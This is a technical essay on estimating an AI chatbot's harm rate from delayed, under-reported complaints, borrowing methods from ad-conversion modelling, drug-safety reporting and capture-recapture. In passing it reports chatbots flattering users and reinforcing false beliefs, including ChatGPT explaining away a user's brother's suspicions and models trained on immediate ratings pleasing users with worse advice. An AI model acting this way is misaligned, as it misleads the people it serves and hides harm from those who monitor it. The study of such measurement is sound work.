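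Log loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened, so lower is better. On Criteo's data, log loss was 0.4076 for a logistic regression that ignored delays, 0.3989 for Chapelle's model and 0.3928 with the new weights. The weighted model took about 2 hours to train, compared with 140 hours for Chapelle's. In a 14-day test on live ads, it won 31% more conversions at 28% higher cost. It bid more because the old model had underestimated the chance of a conversion. In an earlier test on past data from three ad campaigns, the improvement was statistically significant only for the campaign with the longest tracking period, a week.

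### Waiting before assigning a label

A simpler option is to wait a fixed time before labelling each case and adding it to the training data. Li and colleagues found in *Follow the Prophet* that this worked surprisingly well when the waiting time was chosen carefully. Of the methods they compared, only their own did better than this approach with its best waiting time. Their method trains separate models with waits of 1, 7, 14, 21 and 30 days, then learns from older data how much to rely on each. The one-day model came closest to the prediction of a model with complete labels in 9% of cases and the thirty-day model in 25%, so no single wait suited every ad.

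*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes the underlying trade-off, between accurate labels and fresh data. A compromise is to wait briefly, label the silent cases negative, and add a positive copy if a conversion comes later. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, give the weights for this scheme. If u is the chance that a conversion takes longer than the wait, they are

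positive: 1 + p·u

negative: (1 − p)(1 + p·u) / (1 − p + p·u).

With no wait, u is 1 and the weights are the ones Ktena and colleagues used. If the wait is long enough to catch every conversion, u is 0 and both weights are 1.

### Correcting labels with a second model

Reweighting reduces the influence of a wrong negative label but does not replace it with a positive one. Wang and colleagues argue that this loses information when recent conversions differ from older ones. They therefore train a second model to predict the chance w that a click with no conversion so far will still convert. The main model then counts that click as positive with weight w and negative with weight 1 − w. If w is correct, the average training loss is the same as it would be with the final labels.

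The chance w is the same as in the table of silent conversations above, but the second model learns it from past cases rather than relying on an assumed delay curve. Wang and colleagues also use a pretend deadline to create the training data. Clicks that were silent at that deadline are positive examples if they have converted since, and negative examples if they have not. A conversion that arrives after the real deadline therefore counts as a negative example, which weakens the correction for long delays. When they sorted wrongly labelled clicks by delay, the second model's AUC fell from 0.87 for the shortest delays to 0.78 for the longest. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing scores 0.5.

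With 100 complaints a week, this second model would have very little to learn from. If the invented company set its pretend deadline one week back, the five earlier cohorts with complaints still to come would supply 90 positive examples among about 5,000,000 conversations.

### Long delays and two sources of evidence

Recent advertising work deals with delays of up to a month while updating models every hour. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, divide the evidence between two models. The starting point is that, for a click with given features,

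P(conversion within an hour) = P(conversion within 30 days) · F(1 hour),

where F is again the share of eventual conversions that have arrived. Clicks that are one hour old show only the left-hand side. They cannot separate the two factors on the right, so TWICE learns F from the delays of conversions as they come in. Late conversions update only this delay model and leave the conversion model to learn from fresh clicks.

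When traffic changes, the delays of incoming conversions are a biased sample. If the invented chatbot's use doubled this week, 20 of the 110 complaints received, or 18%, would concern conversations less than a week old, although the true first-week share is still 10%. TWICE corrects for this by comparing the number of conversions at each delay with the number expected from all clicks of that age. In the example, the newest cohort is twice as large as the others, so its 20 complaints count as 10 per million conversations, and the estimated share returns to 10%. The correction assumes that the predicted conversion rates are right on average and that delays within each group of similar clicks are stable.

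The groups depend on ten fields, such as the type of conversion and the device, while the conversion model uses every feature. Doubling the number of fields raised the AUC by only 0.0002. A company with few complaints could similarly estimate delays for a few broad topics and use every feature to predict which outputs will draw a complaint.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Criteo's data and on 174 million clicks from a private advertising dataset, of which 0.64% led to a conversion. The table below combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. A score of 0% means a method had the same log loss as a model that ignores delays, and 100% means it matched a model trained on the final labels.

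| Method | Criteo, retrained on all data | Criteo, hourly updates | Private data, hourly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's delay model | 26% | 24% | 5% |
| Reweighting by the share that has arrived | 68% | 43% | 29% |
| Label correction | 84% | 64% | 50% |
| TWICE | not tested | 90% | 90% |

The ranking is the same in all three tests, which is good evidence that the newer methods improve on Chapelle's. The size of the improvement is less certain, because each team's method came first in its own test. Label correction scored 84% when its inventors tested it and 64% when a competing team did, so TWICE may also score lower in other teams' tests. All the older methods did worse on the private data, where conversions are rarer. The datasets differ in other ways too, but this result suggests the methods may do poorly on complaints, which are 64 times rarer than the conversions in the private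 data.

TWICE also ran for eight days on 10% of the traffic of the video app Kwai. Conversions were 2.1% higher than with the existing system, and the ratio of predicted to actual conversions moved from 0.961 to 0.990. This is strong evidence that such a method can produce accurate rates, as long as every conversion is eventually recorded.

### When a later event cancels the first

Some purchases do not last, because the buyer asks for a refund. Luo and colleagues studied this on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. They predict the chance that a click leads to a purchase the buyer keeps:

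P(kept purchase) = P(purchase) · [1 − P(refund | purchase)].

Purchases still to come make the early count of kept purchases too low, and refunds still to come make it too high. In an early comparison, a model that predicted purchases and refunds separately overestimated the number of kept purchases by 4%, while one that predicted kept purchases directly overestimated it by 24%. The full method, TESLA, applies the weights for a short wait to each stage in turn. It closed 81% of the gap in AUC between a model that was never updated and one trained on complete labels, compared with 69% for the best existing method.

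A complaint that reviewers reject has a similar structure:

P(confirmed complaint) = P(complaint) · [1 − P(rejection | complaint)].

Suppose again that one harmless conversation in 10,000 draws a mistaken complaint. Each cohort of the invented chatbot then receives about 200 complaints, half of them false. If reviewers reject exactly the false ones, the complaint rate falls from 0.02% to 0.01%, which is h·r, the eventual complaint rate without false reports. A two-stage model could estimate the lower rate before reviewers finish.

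Unlike a refund, a rejection is a judgement that can be wrong. Reviewers may reject a true complaint because the company has already deleted the transcript, and the rate of confirmed complaints would then fall below h·r. The company also decides how quickly to review complaints and how much evidence to require. If it tightened the standard, rejections would rise without any change in the outputs, and a model trained on earlier reviews would predict too many confirmed complaints until it had been trained on enough new reviews. Even a perfect review would only remove false reports, so the count would still omit harms that nobody reported.

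One event can also lead to several later ones. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the total amount a buyer spends after a click, which grows with each purchase. Only 40% of the final amount came from immediate purchases. A company that measures money lost instead of counting harmful conversations would face the same problem, because a user may report further losses long after the first complaint.

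### Why harm is harder to predict than purchases

A sale is recorded automatically, so once the tracking period is over, an advertiser can treat almost every click without a recorded sale as a true negative. The chatbot company cannot do the same with conversations that draw no complaint, because 1,900 harms a week go unreported. Chapelle's model puts these harms among the conversations that will never draw a complaint. With a pretend deadline, they have no complaint on either date, so the label-correction model learns to leave their labels unchanged. Even a model that scored 100% in the table above would miss them. Its ratio of predicted to actual complaints would be 1, so that check would not reveal the problem.

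The shortage of positive cases is almost as serious. The private dataset in the TWICE test contained about 1.1 million conversions, and at 100 complaints a week the chatbot would need more than 200 years to collect as many. Wang and colleagues also tested label correction on a smaller dataset of in-game payments, with about 12,000 positives, and it did better than the two strongest alternatives. The chatbot would still need more than two years to collect 12,000 complaints. At 100 a week, it can probably support only a small model with a few broad features.

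The chatbot will also have changed long before then. New ad campaigns begin all the time, but old ones continue alongside them, whereas a new model version can replace the old one for every user at once. Suppose the company releases a version every eight weeks. By the time a version is replaced, only its first three cohorts are at least six weeks old, so a company that waits for complete labels could train on just 300 complaints. A delay model could use all 560 received by then, which is the best argument for borrowing these methods. Delays may also carry over from one version to the next better than harm rates do, because the time it takes to notice a lost payment depends mostly on the user's bank statement. This is less likely for false beliefs, because a more persuasive version could keep users convinced for longer, as ChatGPT did with Brooks when it explained away his brother's suspicions.

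Acting on the predictions can also distort the data used to train the next model. If the company contacts users whose conversations look risky and repairs the damage, some of them will no longer complain. The next model would then learn that such conversations are safe, unless the company records its interventions as labels.

For these reasons, the methods predict complaints but cannot estimate the harm rate on their own. They can still help a company choose which conversations to review. In the invented example, a complaint model would rank conversations about payments highly, and these are ten times as likely to be harmful as a random conversation. But it would give a lower rank to the pension conversations, where three quarters of the harm happens.

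## How reporting bias distorts the estimated harm rate

Reporting bias is the error in an estimated harm rate that comes from who complains and what they complain about. Because of it, a complaint model would rank the invented chatbot's pension conversations low, although most of the harm happens there. Even after a perfect correction for delays, the chatbot's complaint rate is only one twentieth of its harm rate.

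### Why one complaint count fits many harm rates

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2019) examines tuberculosis in Brazil, where the law requires doctors to report every case but the official records still miss some. In its basic model, the true number of cases follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and each case independently enters the records with probability π. For the chatbot, λ is N·h, the expected number of harms in a cohort, and π is the reporting probability r.

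To find the chance of exactly k reports, we add up all the true numbers n that could have produced them:

P(k reports) = Σ over n ≥ k of [e^(−λ) · λ^n / n!] · [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · π^k · (1 − π)^(n − k).

The first bracket is the chance of n harms, and the rest is the chance that exactly k of them lead to a report. Now write m for the number of unreported harms, n − k. The two n! terms cancel, and everything that depends on k moves outside the sum:

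P(k reports) = e^(−λ) · (πλ)^k / k! · Σ over m ≥ 0 of [(1 − π)λ]^m / m!.

The remaining sum is the series for e^((1 − π)λ), so

P(k reports) = e^(−πλ) · (πλ)^k / k!.

This is a Poisson distribution with mean πλ. Since λ and π appear only as a product, every pair with the same product gives each possible count the same probability. Statisticians say that λ and π are not identifiable from the counts. All these versions of the chatbot fit its complaints equally well:

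| Harms per week | Harm rate | Reporting probability | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 100% | 100 |
| 400 | 0.04% | 25% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 100 |

With a thousand weeks of data, the analyst could estimate the expected number of complaints very precisely but still could not choose between the rows. If there are no false reports, the harm rate must be at least 0.01%, because r cannot exceed 100%, but the complaints give no useful upper limit. If false reports are possible, the complaints give no lower limit either, since every one of them could be mistaken.

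The number of unreported harms also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean (1 − π)λ, and is independent of the number of reports. So as long as h and r stay the same, a week with 70 complaints and a week with 130 both have 1,900 unreported harms on average.

Allowing for clusters of harm does not help estimate the reporting probability π. Stoner and colleagues show that if the true counts follow a negative binomial distribution with mean λ, the reports do too, with mean πλ and the same dispersion parameter, so the extra variation contains no information about π.

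Data on users help only if the analyst knows whether each variable affects harm or reporting. The Brazilian model uses unemployment and crowded housing to predict the number of cases. It uses the share of patients who start treatment within a day to predict reporting, because that share indicates how well resourced the local programme is. Stoner and colleagues warn that fitting the model does not reveal which role a variable plays. If users over 65 complain twice as often per conversation as other users, the chatbot may harm them more, or they may be more willing to complain. Estimating the overall harm rate also requires outside information, such as some fully reported cases or an independent estimate of the average reporting probability.

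### How much goes unreported

Drug safety has the best evidence on how much harm goes unreported, because researchers can monitor a group of patients closely and then check which of the reactions they found reached the official system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review by Hazell and Shakir, covers 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%.

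That makes the median reporting probability about 6%, close to the 5% in the invented example, but the spread matters more. If the chatbot company knew only that r was between 2% and 18%, its 100 complaints could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 harms. Half of the studies fell outside that range.

These figures may also be out of date. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, note that reporting rules have changed since most such studies, and that most of them examined health professionals rather than patients. The figures are a reason to expect heavy under-reporting of AI harms, but they are not values to use in the formula.

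Surveys of staff can make reporting look better than it is. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, which covers medical devices, found that about 45% of health professionals had encountered a harmful event and about 17% had reported one. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about 38% of the professionals who encountered an event reported at least one. The share of events reported is probably much lower, because a nurse who saw ten events and reported one counts as having reported. The two percentages also come from different sets of studies, whose results varied widely.

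Why do patients stay silent? Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies and grouped the reasons:

| Reason | What patients said | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | They did not recognise the reaction, or did not know that they could report it or how | 10.8% to 72.6% |
| Complacency | Only safe drugs reach the market, and serious reactions are already well known | 14.7% to 35.6% |
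| Lethargy | Reporting takes time and effort | 3.7% to 17.1% |

Some patients thought reporting was the doctor's job, and others had heard nothing back after an earlier report. The ranges are wide partly because the surveys asked different questions, so the surveys are better evidence that these reasons exist than of how common each is. Chatbot users could easily have the same reasons for not reporting, and they usually have no doctor who might report for them.

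### Publicity, new rules and fatigue

Suppose a news story about the chatbot raises r from 5% to 10%. Each cohort then produces 200 complaints instead of 100, and harm seems to have doubled.

The story can also prompt complaints about old conversations. The last ten closed cohorts contain 19,000 harms that nobody would otherwise have reported. If users now report 2% of them, 380 extra complaints arrive, perhaps all within a few days. An analyst who counts complaints by arrival date would see the weekly total jump from 100 to 480.

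New rules have had a similar effect on drug data. Dubrall and colleagues divided 407,882 German reports of suspected reactions by the number of patients with outpatient prescriptions each year. The rate rose from 5.6 reports per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. Reports of serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 10,000 from 2012 to 2020, so the increase came from non-serious ones, which rose from 0.9 to 9.5 per 10,000. (The article gives 2017 as the starting year for that rise, but its own counts match 2012.)

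The most likely cause of the jump is an EU directive that made drug companies forward non-serious reports to the European database, with a transition period that ended in November 2017. Some of these patients would probably have complained to a company anyway. The directive changed whether their complaints reached the database, so r has to include every step between the harm and the record the analyst counts. The number of patients was the right exposure to use, but dividing by it did not remove the jump.

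Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, found the same break in reports about German children. The total number of reports almost doubled in 2018, and non-serious reports reached 3.7 times their 2017 level, although the number of children had fallen since 2000. National authorities had forwarded 85.9% of the reports up to the end of 2017, but only 25.7% in 2018. Both studies use the same European database, so they are not independent. Still, the shift in who forwarded the reports is good evidence that the rule caused the break. According to *Implementation of adverse event reporting for medical devices, India*, reports in India also rose markedly after new rules and simpler procedures.

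Reporting can also fall. German reports dropped from 12.6 per 10,000 patients in 2020 to 10.1 in 2021, and Dubrall and colleagues suggest that doctors had less time and saw fewer patients during the pandemic. Familiarity may also reduce reporting. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 75.6% of physicians said one reason they didn't report reactions was that the reactions were already well known. If chatbot users came to regard invented facts as normal and r fell from 5% to 3%, complaints would drop by 40% without any improvement in the chatbot.

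### False reports

If one harmless conversation in 10,000 draws a mistaken complaint, the complaint rate doubles to 0.02%. That is closer to the true harm rate of 0.2%, but only because the false complaints partly offset the unreported harms. If false complaints were 19 times as common, the company would receive 2,000 complaints about a cohort with 2,000 harms. The complaint rate would then equal the true harm rate, even though 95% of the complaints were false.

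False reports distort the estimate more when harm is rare. With a harm rate of 0.02%, the company would receive 10 true complaints and the same 100 false ones. False reports also make improvement look smaller. If the chatbot's harm rate halved from 0.2% to 0.1%, true complaints would fall from 100 to 50, but total complaints would fall only from 200 to 150.

Even a perfect review of the complaints would not reveal every change in reporting. A news story can raise f along with r, because some readers will blame the chatbot for losses it did not cause. If both doubled, the company would receive 400 complaints and reviewers would still confirm half of them.

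### Groups that complain less

Suppose half of a chatbot's conversations are with users who report 8% of harms, half are with users who report 2%, and each group suffers 1,000 harms a week. The first group sends 80 complaints and the second sends 20, so the chatbot seems four times as safe for the second group, even though both have the same harm rate. A company that decides what to fix by counting complaints would mostly fix the first group's problems.

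In the review by Costa and colleagues, all three studies that linked education to reporting drug reactions found that more educated patients were more likely to report. Single studies found the same for people with higher incomes and people in cities. Older people reported more in two studies and less in a third. Some of this research measured whether people intended to report, so actual reporting may differ.

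Studies disagree about whether men or women are more likely to report. Two studies in the review found that men were, but Dubrall and colleagues suggest that women in Germany may report more, because the rate of reports about women grew 3.5-fold from 2012 to 2020, compared with 2.7-fold for men. Women may also have more non-serious reactions, so the German counts can't show whether they are more likely to report one. A company therefore shouldn't use a group's reporting probability from another country or product without checking it.

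### Severe, embarrassing and fatal harms

The evidence is mixed on whether people report serious harms more reliably than other harms. In five general practice studies covered by *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, 80% of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, however, 95% of serious reactions went unreported.

Aung and colleagues give some extreme cases. Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. But at one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. So even for similar harms, the probability of reporting can depend heavily on the place and the reporting system.

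Severe harms can also take longer to report. In another Australian study, the median time from first symptoms to report was 12 days for severe skin reactions, longer than for other reactions. If chatbot harms follow the same pattern, the early complaints about a cohort will make its harms look milder than they are.

The US regulator's medical device database shows how long reports can be delayed after someone complains. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to pass on what they learn. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a 2025 study of 4,432,548 reports received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers submitted 71% on time, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The headline figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline appears to include 685,094 with missing or invalid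 dates, so about 600,000 were demonstrably late.

| Type of event | Reports | Demonstrably late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

By this measure, manufacturers reported deaths faster than other events. But among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk ones. The true figure for deaths is uncertain because reports often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to an account of the BMJ article in MedTech Dive, a trade publication. More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers, so applying one delay curve to every company would make those three look safer than they were.

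If a user has died, any complaint about the chatbot must come from someone else, such as a relative, doctor or lawyer, who may take it to a court or regulator rather than to the company. Embarrassment probably lowers reporting too, for example when someone would have to disclose an intimate conversation to prove what happened.

Suppose 100 of the chatbot's 2,000 weekly harms are severe, and only 1% of those lead to a complaint. If the company still received 100 complaints in total, one would be about a severe harm and 99 about the rest. Severe harms would then make up 5% of all harms but 1% of complaints.

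### Harms that nobody connects with the AI

People cannot complain about an AI system if they do not know that it played a part. Reports about medical software hint at how much harm could go unreported for this reason. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports about such software in the US device database for 2015 to 2019, among 5.1 million reports about all devices. The count leaves out software built into other devices. It could be low because the software was very safe, because few people used it, or because patients and doctors failed to trace harm back to it.

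A chatbot may harm someone other than the user. *Who's in Charge?* examined Claude conversations and found that the beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what other people think or feel. Some answers described a user's partner as abusive or narcissistic and told the user to leave. If such a judgment is wrong, the partner may be harmed without ever seeing the conversation.

Suppose 500 of the chatbot's 2,000 weekly harms fall on people who do not know the chatbot was involved, and the other 1,500 fall on users, who file all 100 complaints. A survey of harmed users could correctly find that 6.7% of them complain, but dividing 100 by 6.7% would give only 1,500 harms and miss a quarter of the total.

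### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Companies that replace slow complaints with immediate ratings may miss harms, because people can only rate what they know at the time. This may explain why *Who's in Charge?* found above-average approval among users who had adopted a false belief.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how ratings change once people learn the outcome. They trained one shopping chatbot on feedback that simulated users gave straight after the advice, and another on feedback given after those users had seen a simulated outcome. They then recruited 200 people to test both:

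1. Participants received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features they could not see.
2. They asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5.
3. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.
4. Buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, and a return counted as regret.

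| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots got similar first ratings, although one caused almost three times as much regret. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings had no significant correlation with how well the purchase served the buyer. This is strong evidence that early ratings can miss harm, but the gap may be a different size in real use. The purchases were hypothetical, and buyers learned at once whether the product met their needs, whereas real customers might find out months later or never.

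In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight participants spent two weeks using a browser extension that prompted them to rate certain of their own chatbot conversations. It prompted them to rate a conversation again when an email on a similar topic suggested they might have acted on the advice. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 pairs and rose in 8, while perceived harmfulness rose in 15 and fell in none. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed.

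Fifteen changes in the same direction would be strong evidence if they were independent, but the study's p-value is 0.083. The statistical test gives that value for three equal changes, so the higher ratings may have come from just three people. Most of the conversations were about homework, and 44 hours is far too short for a case like Brooks's. The study shows that people revise their ratings, but it is too small to estimate how often.

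Trends in rated conversations are also hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* used a sample of them to study changes between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones. The share with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift between topics cannot explain all of the increase.

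However, the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed. The study also notes that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer ratings are about them. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a week, of which 950 concern basic mistakes and 50 involve a risk of distortion. If the 950 falls by half to 475, the risky share rises from 5% to 9.5%, even though the number of risky conversations is still 50.

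### When a trend survives the bias

A company can sometimes learn whether harm is rising even if it doesn't know the level. The eventual complaint rate, including false reports, is

c = h·r + f·(1 − h).

If r and f·(1 − h) are the same in two periods, the second term cancels when we subtract one complaint rate from the other:

c₂ − c₁ = r · (h₂ − h₁).

The complaint rate then moves in the same direction as the harm rate. When harm is rare, 1 − h is almost 1, so the second term is stable if f is stable. The percentage change is correct only if there are also almost no false reports. The table shows one case in which the conditions hold and three in which r changes. Unless otherwise noted, r starts at 5% and there are no false reports.

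| What happens | Change in harm | Complaints per cohort | Change in complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate doubles, with 100 false complaints before and after | +100% | 200 to 300 | +50% |
| The harm rate falls by 30% while a new complaint button raises r to 8% | −30% | 100 to 112 | +12% |
| The group that reports 2% of harms grows from half to three quarters of conversations, and the rest still report 8% | None | 100 to 70 | −30% |
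| A more flattering model raises the harm rate to 0.3% and lowers r to 3% | +50% | 100 to 90 | −10% |

In the third case, the average falls only because the mix of users changes. No individual user becomes less likely to complain, so a stable r within each group does not guarantee a stable average.

The fourth case is especially hard to rule out for chatbots, because one change to a model can affect both harm and reporting. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, training a model on immediate feedback made users more satisfied with its advice while the advice served them worse. Users who are pleased with bad advice have little reason to complain, so a company that compares complaints before and after releasing a new model can't assume that r stayed the same.

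A company can partly check a trend by following complaints that a known change in reporting should not affect. In Germany, the new duty was to report non-serious reactions. The rate of serious reports stayed flat, which suggests that drugs had not become twice as dangerous. This check still assumes that the reporting of serious reactions was stable.

When r is low, a small change in how many harmed people complain can create a large false trend. If the chatbot's complaints rise by half, the whole increase could come from r rising from 5% to 7.5%, which takes only 50 more complaints a week from the 2,000 people harmed.

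## Estimating the reporting probability without an audit

If a company knew the reporting probability r and the false-report rate f, it could work out the harm rate from the eventual complaint rate c. Rearranging c = h·r + f·(1 − h) gives

h = (c − f) / (r − f).

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) uses a similar relation for groups of people and measures each group's reporting rates against the population average. For the invented chatbot, with no false reports, dividing the complaint rate of 0.01% by an r of 5% gives the true harm rate of 0.2%. If the company wrongly believed that r was 10%, it would estimate a harm rate of 0.1%.

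The reporting probability r cannot be estimated from complaint totals alone. Without an audit, a company can try to estimate it from repeat reports about the same incident, overlap between separate lists of complaints, outside knowledge about reporting, or features of the conversations that drew complaints. Each approach relies on an assumption that often fails for chatbots.

### Repeat reports about one incident

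New York residents report problems such as fallen trees to the city's 311 service. A neighbourhood that sends few reports may have few problems, or its residents may rarely report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeat reports to distinguish these cases. The first report shows that an incident exists, and later reports about the same incident show how quickly people report such incidents.

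The model assumes that reports about an open incident arrive independently, at a constant rate λ. Nobody knows when the incident began, so the count starts just after the first report. It stops when the city inspects the problem or orders work on it, or after 100 days. The estimated rate is

λ = (all reports after the first) / (all days of observation),

with both totals taken over every reported incident.

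Suppose a city receives 100 further reports over 1,000 incident-days. Then the reporting rate λ is 0.1 a day, and the average delay before a first report is 1/λ, or 10 days. The chance that no one ever reports an incident lasting 20 days is e^(−0.1 × 20), or 13.5%. If residents reported 865 such incidents, about 1,000 probably occurred.

That last step requires knowing how long incidents last, including the unreported ones. If half the incidents lasted 5 days and half lasted 35, the average would still be 20 days, but 32% would go unreported. Liu and colleagues don't need these durations because they estimate reporting rates and delays, not the total number of incidents.

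Counting the first report would make λ too high, because every incident in the records has one. Ending the observation period at the last report also makes λ too high. In simulations with a true rate of 2, ending it there produced estimates between 8.6 and 9.0, while the correct period gave about 2. The city can inspect an incident sooner because it has drawn many reports, as long as the timing depends only on the reports so far.

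In New York, Liu and colleagues started with 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. Their main analysis covered 81,638 inspected incidents, because the parks department marked duplicate reports only for incidents that were inspected. Residents reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal tree damage. They reported problems about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens, after adjustment for the type and severity of the problem. Reporting was faster where incomes were higher and more people had degrees.

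The Chicago data covered more than 900,000 requests about streets and water. People again reported urgent problems faster, but reporting was slower in areas with higher incomes and more graduates.

Tropical Storm Isaias brought down trees at a roughly known time on 4 August 2020, which allowed a direct test of the New York estimates. The correlation between estimated and actual delays was 0.88 when Liu and colleagues sorted incidents into 30 groups by estimated delay, but only 0.20 for individual incidents. The method is therefore much better at estimating a group's average delay than at predicting the delay for a single incident. The test includes only trees that somebody reported, so it cannot confirm how many went unreported.

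The estimated delays depend heavily on the version of the model. The main version allows for incidents that can never draw a second report, perhaps because officials have marked the tree as already reported, and their estimated share is 66%. The table compares average delays for the most dangerous hazards with and without this allowance. The second row is derived from the coefficients Liu and colleagues published for the simpler version.

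| Version of the model | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Some incidents can draw only one report | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Every incident can draw more reports | 12.0 days | 12.4 days |

Both versions rank the types of problem in the same order, but without the allowance the delays are three to five times as long and the difference between the boroughs almost disappears. The method therefore gives stronger evidence about which problems people report fastest than about the reporting probability itself.

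### Which AI harms have several witnesses

Liu and colleagues say their method works mainly for public incidents, which different people can come across and report, rather than private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment. A deepfake (a realistic fake video or image made with AI) fits the method well if it is on a public platform, because many viewers can report it before the platform removes it.

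The method could also apply to a faulty answer that a chatbot gives to many users. If the chatbot gave thousands of people the wrong tax deadline, the company could treat the error as one incident and count the complaints about it. The method would then estimate how many such errors went unreported, but not how many people each error harmed.

A private chat usually has only one witness, so there may be no second report about the same conversation. If none of the hypothetical chatbot's 100 weekly complaints is a second report, the formula gives a reporting rate of zero, even though 5% of harmed users complained. Repeated messages from one person do not solve this. For example, Brooks emailed OpenAI's support team repeatedly, and counting each email as a report from a new witness would make reporting look much more likely than it is. Liu and colleagues removed repeat callers in New York by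 matching names, phone numbers and email addresses.

Publicity can also make reports depend on each other. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that social media posts about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users, show which kinds of problem can go viral but cannot establish how common a problem is. If one popular post prompts a hundred others, the extra posts would make the repeat-report method overestimate the reporting rate.

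### The overlap between two lists

Some harmed users complain to the company, some to a regulator, and some to both. The overlap gives another way to estimate the total, called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count wild animals. Let N be the number of harms, n₁ the number on the company's list, n₂ the number on the regulator's list, and m the number on both. If filing a support ticket makes someone neither more nor less likely to contact the regulator, the regulator hears from the same share of ticket filers as of all harmed users:

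m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so N = n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose one of the chatbot's cohorts leads to 100 support tickets and 40 complaints to a regulator, with 8 harms on both lists. The regulator has heard about 8% of the harms with tickets. If it has heard about 8% of all harms, its 40 complaints imply 500 harms. The true number is 2,000:

| | Regulator complaint | No regulator complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
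| Support ticket | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| No support ticket | 32 | 1,868 | 1,900 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The company doesn't know about the 1,868 harms on neither list. People who complain once are more likely to complain again, so 8% of ticket filers also contacted the regulator, compared with 1.7% of the others. If the two decisions had been independent, only 2 harms would have appeared on both lists. Instead 8 did, which makes the estimated total a quarter of the true one. The company would therefore estimate its reporting probability at 20%, when it is 5%.

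This kind of dependence is common in public health and causes underestimates there too, according to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017). The same paper notes that lists can also overlap too little, as with child injuries recorded by hospitals and by the police. This could happen to a chatbot company if it refunded people who filed tickets, leaving them no reason to contact the regulator. With only one harm on both lists, the estimate would be 4,000.

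Errors in matching the lists have a similar effect. If the company missed half of the shared cases, for example because people used different email addresses, the overlap would fall from 8 to 4 and the estimate would double to 1,000, which would happen to be closer to the truth.

### Weaker assumptions about the lists

Sometimes the dependence comes from a difference between groups that the analyst can observe. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for these estimates, gives the example of patient lists from two hospitals, which may be independent once the analyst accounts for where patients live.

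For the chatbot, the difference could be the topic. Of the 100 tickets, 85 concern payments, where 17% of harmed users complain, and 15 concern pensions, where 1% do. Suppose the regulator's 40 complaints divide in the same proportion, 34 to 6, and the lists are independent within each topic. The expected overlap is then 5.84, and the two-list formula gives about 685 harms. Applying the formula to each topic separately would recover the true 500 payment harms and 1,500 pension harms.

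But the expected overlap for pensions is only 0.06 a week, or about one shared case every 17 weeks. In most weeks the pension estimate would require dividing by zero. To get an estimate, the company would have to combine many cohorts, and the chatbot might change in the meantime.

A third list, such as posts on a public forum, allows a different assumption. The analyst can measure how strongly filing a ticket is associated with complaining to a regulator among people who posted, then assume the association is equally strong among people who did not. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes the general version of this approach. It warns that the assumption becomes hard to interpret with more than three lists, and that the standard model requires some cases in every combination of lists.

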